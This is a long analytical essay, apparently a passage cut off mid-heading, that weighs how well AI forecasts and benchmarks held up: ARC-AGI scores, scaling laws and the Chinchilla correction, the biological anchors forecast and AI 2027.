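According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles at about $26 each, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, at about $4,560 each. People had solved such puzzles for about $5 each. OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, which would be about 300, and gave no further details.

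ARC Prize now requires developers to report costs along with scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, found systems with similar accuracy that differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But cost is only a rough proxy for efficiency as Chollet defined it, which depends on how much experience a system needs.

ARC-AGI-3 measures experience more directly. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan, and their score depends on how few actions they take to finish each level compared with people. Humans can solve all the games.

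The score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which preserves only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. The adapter seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize publishes both scores, but believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, where the best score is now 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

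### What Chollet said before and after o3

In June 2024, six months before the o3 result, Chollet told the podcaster Patel that making language models larger increased their skill but not their intelligence (*Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*). He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did, he would want to know whether developers had trained it on millions of similar puzzles.

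Chollet thought the models lacked a way to adapt during the test. Jack Cole, a contestant, had reached 35% with a small model by retraining it on each puzzle as it arrived. Chollet said such a model would score 1% or 2% without that step. He would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases of them adapting to truly new tasks.

When o3 passed 80%, Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that o3 searched through many chains of reasoning and in effect wrote a new program, in ordinary language, for each puzzle. He wrote that this fixed the main weakness of language models, and that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced the same result.

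His explanation isn't ad hoc, because he had named the missing ingredient in June. But his forecast about 80% should still count as a miss. He could say that o3 was no longer just a language model, yet by his own account a language model guided the search and carried out the steps. To his credit, he didn't dismiss the score as memorisation, though he had prepared that objection.

How much credit Chollet deserves for identifying what models lacked depends on whom we compare him with. Patel told him that many supporters of scaling also expected models to need extra computation while solving a problem, and thought this would be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet replied that it was "everything". The o3 result favours him over anyone who thought larger models would be enough, but hardly over the people Patel described, who were arguably closer to right about how hard the addition would be.

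| Statement by Chollet or ARC Prize | Was it risky? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC is best approached by generating programs (2019) | Yes, because deep learning dominated the field | Largely right |
| Researchers must first hand-code basic concepts (2019) | Yes | Wrong |
| A language model probably won't reach 80% within a year (June 2024) | Yes | Wrong after six months |
| Adaptation during the test is the missing part (June 2024) | Somewhat, since many opponents agreed | Right |
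| o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 (December 2024) | No, because early tests already pointed that way | Right |
| AI will need more actions than people (before ARC-AGI-3) | Yes | Wrong by September 2026 |

One of the two claims from 2019 held up, and the other did not. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87% and 76% on the two contest leaderboards with agents that test programs and hypotheses on limited hardware. Both approaches are program synthesis much as Chollet imagined it, but they use general language models instead of his hand-coded language of concepts. GPT-6 Astra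 made up its own shorthand for objects, rules and plans.

The last forecast in the table matters most, because ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions. ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize reported this miss itself, but only after the event, so we don't know how confident it had been.

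### Whether "Summits and Goalposts" is right

gus1365199 called the ARC series progressive in 2026, when GPT-5.5 was scoring 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The essay contrasts Chollet with critics who start from the conclusion that AI isn't intelligent and find a new reason after each success. Chollet instead builds each test from a theory of what intelligence is, so the essay concludes that he won't have moved the goalposts when ARC-AGI-4 comes out.

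Chollet's 2019 paper supports this more than the essay mentions. It lists ARC's fixed format as a weakness and suggests letting solvers interact with a task and scoring them by how much feedback they need. ARC-AGI-3 does something close to that, so Chollet had the outline of it five years before o3. In Lakatos's terms, the change follows the programme's own plan.

But a harder test is not a prediction. Le Verrier expected Galle to find a planet at the position he had calculated, whereas the essay calls each test a "probably false" summit.

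ARC Prize gave a similar warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3: a top score would not prove AGI. That was honest, and it means nobody can accuse the organisation of changing the meaning of success afterwards. But it also makes the benchmark a weaker test of Chollet's theory. If a low score shows a gap and a high score shows only that AI has made progress, neither result can count against the theory. Chollet's programme has a mixed record by the essay's own standard that good critics "stake new predictions".

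### Tests chosen because models fail them

ARC Prize says the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. A designer who looks for a gap will usually find one. Suppose someone drafts 40 kinds of puzzle that people find easy, and a model has an independent 90% chance of matching people on each kind. The chance that it falls short on at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or over 98%. A test made only from the kinds it failed would show a huge gap, even though the model matches people on about nine kinds in ten.

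The gaps are still real. ARC Prize tested the ARC-AGI-3 games on about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. In spring 2026, ordinary people could do something that the best models could not. But the selection of tasks makes it hard to tell whether such a failure reflects a deep lack of intelligence or a local weakness.

How long a gap lasts is better evidence than its size at release. The gap lasted five years on ARC-AGI-1, about one year on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Faster progress in AI could explain this trend, but so could each test exposing a shallower weakness than the last. Zeng and colleagues raised scores sharply with a new harness, which suggests that much of the ARC-AGI-3 gap was shallow, at least on the public games. Chollet's supporters can fairly reply that the harness supplied the program-writing he had called for,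 but GPT-5.6 needed a better working routine rather than a new kind of model.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Systems that hardly anyone would call generally intelligent can solve many ARC puzzles. By the end of 2024, a large combination of contest programs that used little compute could score 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

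The next test could change the standard as well as the difficulty. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and aim it at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people don't find invention easy. If they can't do the new tasks either, ARC Prize should say whether AI has met the old criterion. It could also earn credit for a new prediction by stating beforehand which kind of system will pass first and which improvements won't help.

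### What would count against the theory

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 would make the test obsolete without refuting Chollet's view of intelligence. He never said that machines couldn't be intelligent in his sense, and a system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person would fit his definition.

It would be more damaging if ARC-AGI-3 scores had little relation to how well systems learn other things. Chollet wrote in 2019 that researchers should check whether ARC scores predict success outside the test. To avoid the selection problem, people with no stake in the result could write a set of unfamiliar tasks that humans find easy, and fix the set before trying any model on it. Systems that do well on ARC-AGI-3 should learn these tasks much faster than systems that do badly. If they don't, Chollet could keep his definition but would lose his main evidence about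 which machines meet it. *PotARCin* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model that has found the rule of an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse it on closely related problems.

Some existing evidence is awkward for Chollet. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a month after METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture. Chollet could answer that models have trained so heavily on code and mathematics that these successes show skill rather than intelligence. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that the same models should do badly at unfamiliar work with little training data, and that the models which mastered ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn should do much better at such work.

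Testing Chollet's claim that size adds no intelligence would take a different experiment. It would compare models of increasing size, trained only to predict text, that could see the game so far but not search, run code or reason at length. If scores rose to the human level with size alone, he would be wrong. Astra has been tested under conditions partly like these. With its reasoning effort set to "none" and the adapter on, it scored 96.7%, against 98.6% at the maximum setting. This doesn't refute Chollet, because turning the setting down can't undo whatever training taught Astra to reason, and Astra could still learn from the record of its own moves.

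In 2024 Chollet described prompting a frozen model as "static inference", in which the model learns nothing on the fly. Frieder's system doesn't retrain on the test games either, and learns each one only through its context and its own files. If that counts as adapting, frozen models can adapt, and Chollet has to give up part of his 2024 explanation of why they couldn't.

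## When the proposed cause of progress changes: the scaling thesis after 2024

Chollet thought making language models larger gave them more skill but no more intelligence. Supporters of the scaling thesis expected larger models to become generally intelligent. By the end of 2024, some of the best-known supporters still expected progress to continue but credited it to a different cause. People use "scaling" for a measured law and for two much larger claims, so whether this change was a refinement or a rescue depends on which of these the supporters had been defending.

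### One measured law and two larger claims

The law concerns *loss*, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. A loss of 1.7 means the actual next token typically got a probability of about 18%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a power law in three quantities. Each formula applies when the other two quantities aren't holding the model back:

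- **Model size:** L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- **Data:** L = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **Computation:** L = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The scaling law implies diminishing returns. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Reducing the loss by another 11% requires another tenfold increase in computation.

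A larger claim is that lower loss brings useful abilities, such as reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss improved performance on relevant tasks. The largest claim is that continued scaling leads to general intelligence. The formulas contain no term for intelligence, so they do not imply this.

It is possible to accept scaling laws without accepting the rest of the scaling thesis. Thane Ruthenis, who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, took this position in his March 2025 essay *A Bear Case*. He believed in scaling laws but said that they measure how well a model predicts text, not how useful or intelligent it is.

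### The Chinchilla correction

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to divide extra computation between model size and data. For ten times as much computation, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much data. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote. Developers followed this advice and over the next two years built models of up to 530 billion parameters while keeping the data at about 300 billion tokens.

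Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their scaling laws must eventually break down. Under their recipe, data grew so slowly as computation increased that the loss predicted from computation would at some point fall below what the data could support. They estimated that the laws would fail by 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there.

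In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found a mistake in Kaplan and colleagues' recipe for dividing computation between model size and data. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times as much computation. The mistake came partly from the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the model. It should decline over the full length of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run. The losses they measured partway through long runs were therefore higher than short runs with their own schedules would have produced. Most of their models were also very small.

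This revision kept the power law and changed an auxiliary assumption about how to divide the budget. It had independent support, because anyone could check the effect of the learning rate. It also made a risky prediction. DeepMind had trained a model called Gopher with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much data, would do better for the same computation. Kaplan's recipe pointed to a model at least as large as Gopher. The DeepMind team then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla:

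| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (varied language tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla also predicted text better in every category of a large test collection, although Hoffmann and colleagues warned that its bigger training set might have included some of the test material. Its MMLU score surprised Steinhardt's forecasters in 2022 and beat even their 63.4% forecast for June 2023.

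The prediction about Gopher's compute budget came true, and equal growth also held on two other datasets, including one of computer code. The longer extrapolations, such as the estimate that a model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, remained untested. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of the data and found that one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods had given implausibly narrow confidence intervals. The corrected fit agreed better with the other two methods, which strengthened the case for equal growth.

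The Chinchilla recipe gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but a smaller model is cheaper to run once customers start using it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers therefore now train small models on much more data than the recipe calls for. Their goal has changed, so this doesn't count against the scaling law.

The law passed another severe test in 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. The revised law has therefore been progressive in Lakatos's sense. But OpenAI also wrote that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict, so the law's success didn't fully extend to the claim about abilities.

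### Smaller gains and a new method

In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg each reported that leading developers were disappointed with their next models. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of scaling's most prominent advocates, told Reuters that the gains from more pretraining had levelled off.

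These reports counted against the expectation that each larger model would feel like as big an advance as the last. They didn't show that the loss law had failed, because the companies hadn't published the losses. A shortage of good text could also explain the disappointment, and the formula for data already implies that loss stops falling if data stops growing.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. By the company's own figures, it solved 37% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a much cheaper model that reasons before it answers, solved 87%. Pretraining still brought gains, but reasoning brought larger ones for less money. Ruthenis dismissed GPT-4.5 as only subtly better than GPT-4, though he conceded in a footnote that it had slightly exceeded his expectations.

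Developers make a *reasoning model* by training a pretrained model on problems whose answers software can check. The model writes out its reasoning, and training rewards it when the final answer is right. Over many attempts it learns to try different approaches and correct its own mistakes. Users can then let it reason for longer on harder problems.

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, two months before the reports of smaller gains. It published graphs in which accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason. Supporters who turned to this explanation in November therefore hadn't invented it to cover a failure. The graphs also implied that more of both would bring further gains. OpenAI announced o3 in December, with much higher scores in mathematics and on Chollet's puzzles, and later said that it had increased both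 training computation and reasoning by another factor of ten.

Only some supporters of the scaling thesis had predicted the turn to reasoning models. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that computation during play could substitute for computation during training. Supporters who held this broad view could treat reasoning models as an expected development, but those who had said that larger pretrained models would be enough had made a claim that developers were now abandoning.

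### Whether "unhobbling" named the cause in advance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI that spring, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He estimated that training computation was growing about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude) and that better algorithms provided a similar gain, so that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

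His third source of progress was *unhobbling*. He thought that simple limitations kept models from using abilities they already had, and that developers could remove those limitations. His examples included training on human feedback, writing out intermediate steps, using tools and reading longer inputs.

The category of unhobbling explains too much. Aschenbrenner gave no unit for it and accepted that it was hard to put on the same scale as the other two sources. Almost any improvement that didn't come from computation or efficiency could count as unhobbling. If pretraining had disappointed and an entirely different technique had made up the shortfall, he could have called that unhobbling too.

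Aschenbrenner was much more exact in one passage. He wrote that models could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of thought, equivalent to a person thinking for a few minutes. He suggested that some reinforcement learning might teach them to notice errors, make plans and search for solutions, so that they could use millions of tokens. OpenAI released a model along these lines three months later. The passage deserves credit as a prediction because he identified the method, the problem it would solve and the kind of improvement to expect.

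How much credit Aschenbrenner deserves is harder to say. He had worked at OpenAI, and Reuters had reported in November 2023 on a project there that some staff thought might be a breakthrough in reasoning. If he knew that early experiments were working, his success is better evidence that he was well informed than that his theory was right. Chollet also told Patel in June 2024, the month Aschenbrenner published his forecast, that models lacked a way to adapt while solving a problem. The arrival of o1 therefore favours Aschenbrenner over Chollet on how easily developers could add this ability, but hardly on what was missing.

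Several people have since graded the essay. Nathan Delisle checked its figures after one year and found the predicted growth in effective compute roughly right, although individual models fell up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. Jamie Harris reviewed a wider range of claims in March 2026. The essay's forecasts concern quite different things:

| Forecast | What it tests | Record by mid-2026 |
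|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | Supply of inputs | Roughly right |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | Willingness to invest | Ahead of the forecast |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of about $100 billion a year | Demand | Behind, at $60 billion on Harris's most generous figure |
| Models outdo college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | Ability | On track, judging by benchmarks |
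| Open models fade | Whether leading methods stay secret | Wrong, since open models were only months behind |
| Models can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Progress towards AGI | Not yet due |

Only the two forecasts about what models can do directly test whether scaling brings general intelligence. Companies could buy all the chips Aschenbrenner expected and still get disappointing models, so accurate forecasts of spending and computation say little about his mechanism. (Estimates of algorithmic progress matter even more to the biological anchors forecast.)

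### The critics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing with Benedikt Ströbl, responded to the reports in December 2024 with the article *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* They thought it was too early to declare the end of model scaling. Their main complaint was that industry leaders had presented model scaling as a dependable route to better AI and then, within weeks, switched to saying that longer reasoning was the way forward. They concluded that the leaders' forecasts deserved little trust, because insiders weren't much better informed than outsiders and had money at stake.

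Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism was that the leaders had been wrong about the cause of progress, and the usual reply, that capability kept rising, doesn't answer it. The evidence for that rise includes the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which draws on tests of more than 30 leading models. The institute found an "extraordinary pace of development" and said that models were matching or surpassing human experts in a growning number of areas. This is a good answer to anyone who thought that AI had stopped improving.

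OpenAI had been developing reasoning models for some time before it released o1, so some insiders knew what might come next, and the charge of ignorance goes too far. But their public statements were a poor guide to it. This is a reason to give more weight to dated technical claims, such as the o1 graphs, than to a chief executive's general confidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected longer reasoning to bring uneven gains, with the largest in areas such as mathematics and coding, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Results since then mostly fit this prediction. AI has helped to settle famous mathematical problems. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such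 as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, it concluded that they could not yet automate those jobs. The prediction's success doesn't strongly favour the critics, because many developers also knew that reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer.

Ruthenis made riskier predictions in *A Bear Case*. He expected models to master FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but the best score was about 41%. He expected training on reasoning to produce reliable tools for certain fixed tasks but not to generalise much beyond areas where answers are easy to check. He also predicted that longer reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", and said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be wrong.

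The proofs of 2026 count heavily against Ruthenis's doubt that longer reasoning would produce major shifts even in mathematics. He could still say that his condition hasn't been met, since mathematicians have plenty of unsolved problems, but by the standard he set himself, he should now reconsider the rest of his position. He deserves credit for saying in advance what kind of result should make him do so, which few supporters of scaling have done.

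His forecast that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would bring ever smaller improvements is nearly impossible to grade. He meant models with about 100 and 10,000 times the scale of GPT-4, and he already suspected that OpenAI would use the name GPT-5 for a combination of existing products. Strong results from a model called GPT-6 therefore don't refute his forecast about pretraining at that scale, and supporters can't use the name as evidence that such pretraining worked.

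### Competing explanations in late 2026

Pretraining continued. In July 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, said it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to FutureSearch. Google announced the first model of that generation, Gemini 4 Argon, at the end of September.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon 53 points on an index of general ability, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. The 23-point gap exaggerates the jump, because Google had not released a large model for more than seven months and Argon was only 12 points ahead of the best of Google's smaller Flash models. Argon also produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so part of its score may come from longer reasoning.

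In October, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google's internal measure of capability had been rising steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computation and more organisational investment. The scaling thesis would lead us to expect a gain from more computation, but organisational investment could mean better management or more staff, which are not scaling in the usual sense. Because Google's explanation combines the two causes, the score supports the thesis only weakly. It would support the thesis much more if Google had estimated beforehand how much the extra computation alone would add.

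METR gives a different explanation for Anthropic's progress, attributing most of the company's recent doubling in pace to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

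Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But neither METR's team nor the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had built a forecast around the result, which is one mark of a real surprise. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

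If METR is right, extra computation explains less of the recent acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy also distinguishes between causes of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy sets a threshold of twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase must plausibly come from automated research rather than from growth in computation or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

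Google and Anthropic could both be right about themselves, since they organise their research differently. But AI also writes most of Google's production code, so writing code with AI evidently isn't enough to accelerate a laboratory. Google later gave a different account. In an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He may have meant a change since the October report, or used the term more loosely. Until Google says which, we shouldn't count Argon as evidence for automated research.

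### What could still count against scaling

More computation, used in several ways, has continued to increase capability. But the prediction that larger pretrained models would be enough failed, and its supporters should record it as a miss even though o1 and o3 kept the wider trend going. Marcus goes further and counts the reasoning models that use tools as evidence for neurosymbolic AI.

Defenders of the broad thesis can point to computer chips. When it became harder to pack in more transistors, engineers kept improving other things that buyers cared about, such as the energy each calculation used. AI developers also want useful systems and will switch methods when one stops producing gains. Skeptics prefer the example of passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster decades ago although airlines would have liked more speed. We can't tell from these examples whether AI progress will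 resemble that of chips or aircraft.

Each time supporters of the broad thesis accept another cause of progress, the thesis becomes harder to refute, and improvements in AI become weaker evidence for it. If pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and automated research all count as scaling, almost any route to AGI would confirm it. Supporters could make it easier to refute by predicting how much capability a given increase in computation will bring, including on work that software can't easily check. If computation kept growing as planned but AI stopped improving at that kind of work, that would count against the thesis. So would progress that continued just as fast after computation stopped growing, because something else would then be driving it.

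## When dates and parameters are changed: biological anchors and AI 2027

A forecast is easier to test when it turns growth in computation into a date. The biological anchors forecast did this in 2020. In 2025, *AI 2027* gave dates for a series of milestones, partly by extending a trend in AI capabilities. The forecasters have since moved both sets of dates by years, and they published enough of their reasoning for outsiders to see which assumptions they changed.

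### How biological anchors worked

Cotra wrote the forecast at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning roughly one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She needed four estimates:

- how much computation the training would take with the algorithms of 2020
- how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount
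- how fast computation would get cheaper
- how much a developer would spend on one training run

The last three determine how fast effective compute grows. The forecast date is the year when effective compute catches up with the requirement.

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra based several guesses on biology and called them anchors. The main ones start from the computing capacity of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the system has to learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most demanding anchor is all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and got a median date of around 2050.

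In 2023 Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared the models' inputs with data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander, who also helped to write *AI 2027*, describes the results in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (Confusingly, Epoch AI's figure for computation alone, without better algorithms, is also 3.6-fold.)

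Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for developers running each training job for longer. Their large mistake was to forecast that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3 times.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown about image recognition. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the task. Progress is slow where researchers have already made the easy gains, as they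 had for AlexNet, and fast at the frontier.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the gap between 2020's models and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a steady rate of growth, closing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth) years. The forecast's total growth is 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing 1.3-fold, which implies that computation itself would grow about 2.8-fold a year.

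| Inputs | Algorithms | Computation | Effective compute | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original forecast | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown's rate, without Cotra's reduction | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 3.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 13 |
| All of Epoch AI's rates | 3.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the calculated date moves from 2042 to 2032. The full models are more complicated and give other dates, but the table shows the sources of this ten-year change. Cotra's reduction accounts for about four years, and her reliance on AlexNet for about five more.

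### Whether the corrected date is a prediction

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in 2030. Alexander remarks that this "matches the current vibes".

The match is weak evidence for the model. By Worrall's rule, data used to set a parameter don't support the core, which here is the claim that AGI arrives once effective compute reaches a threshold estimated from biology. Crox would have entered the growth rates of 2020 to 2025 whatever they had been. Agreement with other forecasters adds little, since they had seen the same five years of progress.

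But the correction is a refit rather than a rescue, because Epoch AI measured the growth rates for other purposes, and anyone who accepts them has to accept everything else they imply. The refit is a new forecast dated 2025, so it deserves credit only for what it correctly predicts after that.

The 2020 forecast of AGI hasn't strictly failed either. AGI has no agreed arrival date yet, and a median of 2050 allows for earlier and later dates. So far Cotra has been wrong about a growth rate. If AGI arrives around 2030, that will count heavily against her original numbers, which according to Alexander gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median.

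Nobody has tested the biological part. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute has grown by about six orders of magnitude since 2020, which is half the distance. If it has grown by fifteen orders by 2035 and AGI still hasn't arrived, the anchor based on the human brain will have failed, and supporters would have to shift their weight to the most demanding anchors.

### Alexander's defence and the replies

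Alexander thinks the forecast got nearly everything right. Progress did come from computation, and effective compute turned out to be a useful measure of it. In reply to critics who mocked the stranger anchors, he points out that the highest and lowest cancel out, and that the date barely changes if we keep only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours or days ahead. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent the least time on algorithms. With her one estimate for algorithmic progress corrected, her report would have made a startling claim in 2020 that looks prescient now.

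Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the whole method was unsound, because averaging guesses about something nobody understands doesn't produce knowledge. Extreme anchors cancelling out doesn't answer his objection. If the high and low ends of a forecast rested on implausible assumptions, we would doubt the middle too.

Defenders could reply that errors in rough estimates often offset one another, but this works for quantities, not growth rates. If five quantities are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be off by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7. Cotra's figure for algorithms was too low by a factor of 2.3 a year, which compounds to more than 20,000 over twelve years. No plausible error in a single year's spending could have offset that.

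Yudkowsky also expected a new paradigm that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture. Alexander says none has appeared, while some critics count reasoning models as one. Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates didn't depend on a new paradigm. He reasoned that before the 2050s, either deep learning would pay off or people would find something better. So far his argument has held up better than Cotra's median, but it gave no date that could have turned out wrong.

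Two other critics deserve more credit than people who merely doubted that anyone could forecast AI, because their objections were more specific. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, and noted in passing that its forecast for algorithms came from a single paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also wrote that she should have entered a range of possible rates instead of a single value, which would have widened her range of dates.

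The most uncomfortable objection is that Cotra might have adjusted another parameter if she had started with the right rate of algorithmic progress and got a date in the early 2030s. Some critics suspect she would have kept adjusting, quite sincerely, until the answer no longer shocked her colleagues. If they are right, correcting one number doesn't show what the method would have produced.

We can't know whether Cotra chose her parameters in 2020 to reach a respectable date. She did choose to lower the rate of algorithmic progress, and Alexander concedes that her smaller errors also pushed the date later. But she told readers that they might reasonably adjust the rate either way and gave them a tool for doing so, and in 2022 she shortened her own median to 2040, which is some evidence that she wasn't set on a respectable date. Forecasters can protect themselves against such suspicion by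 publishing their parameters before they calculate the date.

### What AI 2027 predicted

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

The timeline in the AI 2027 scenario was earlier than its authors' medians. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Newspapers later reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several of these reports compared the old *mode*, the single most likely year, with a new *median*,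 the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. For events that might come very late, the median is usually later than the mode, so part of the reported delay came from switching between the two.

Building a scenario from the most likely next step also tends to make it too fast. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of taking two months, a 30% chance of taking four and a 20% chance of taking eight. Choosing the most likely length for every step gives a total of ten months. But there is only a 3% chance that all five steps go that quickly, and the average total is 19 months. If events unfold more slowly than the scenario describes, that may therefore be what its authors should have expected.

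### METR's time horizons

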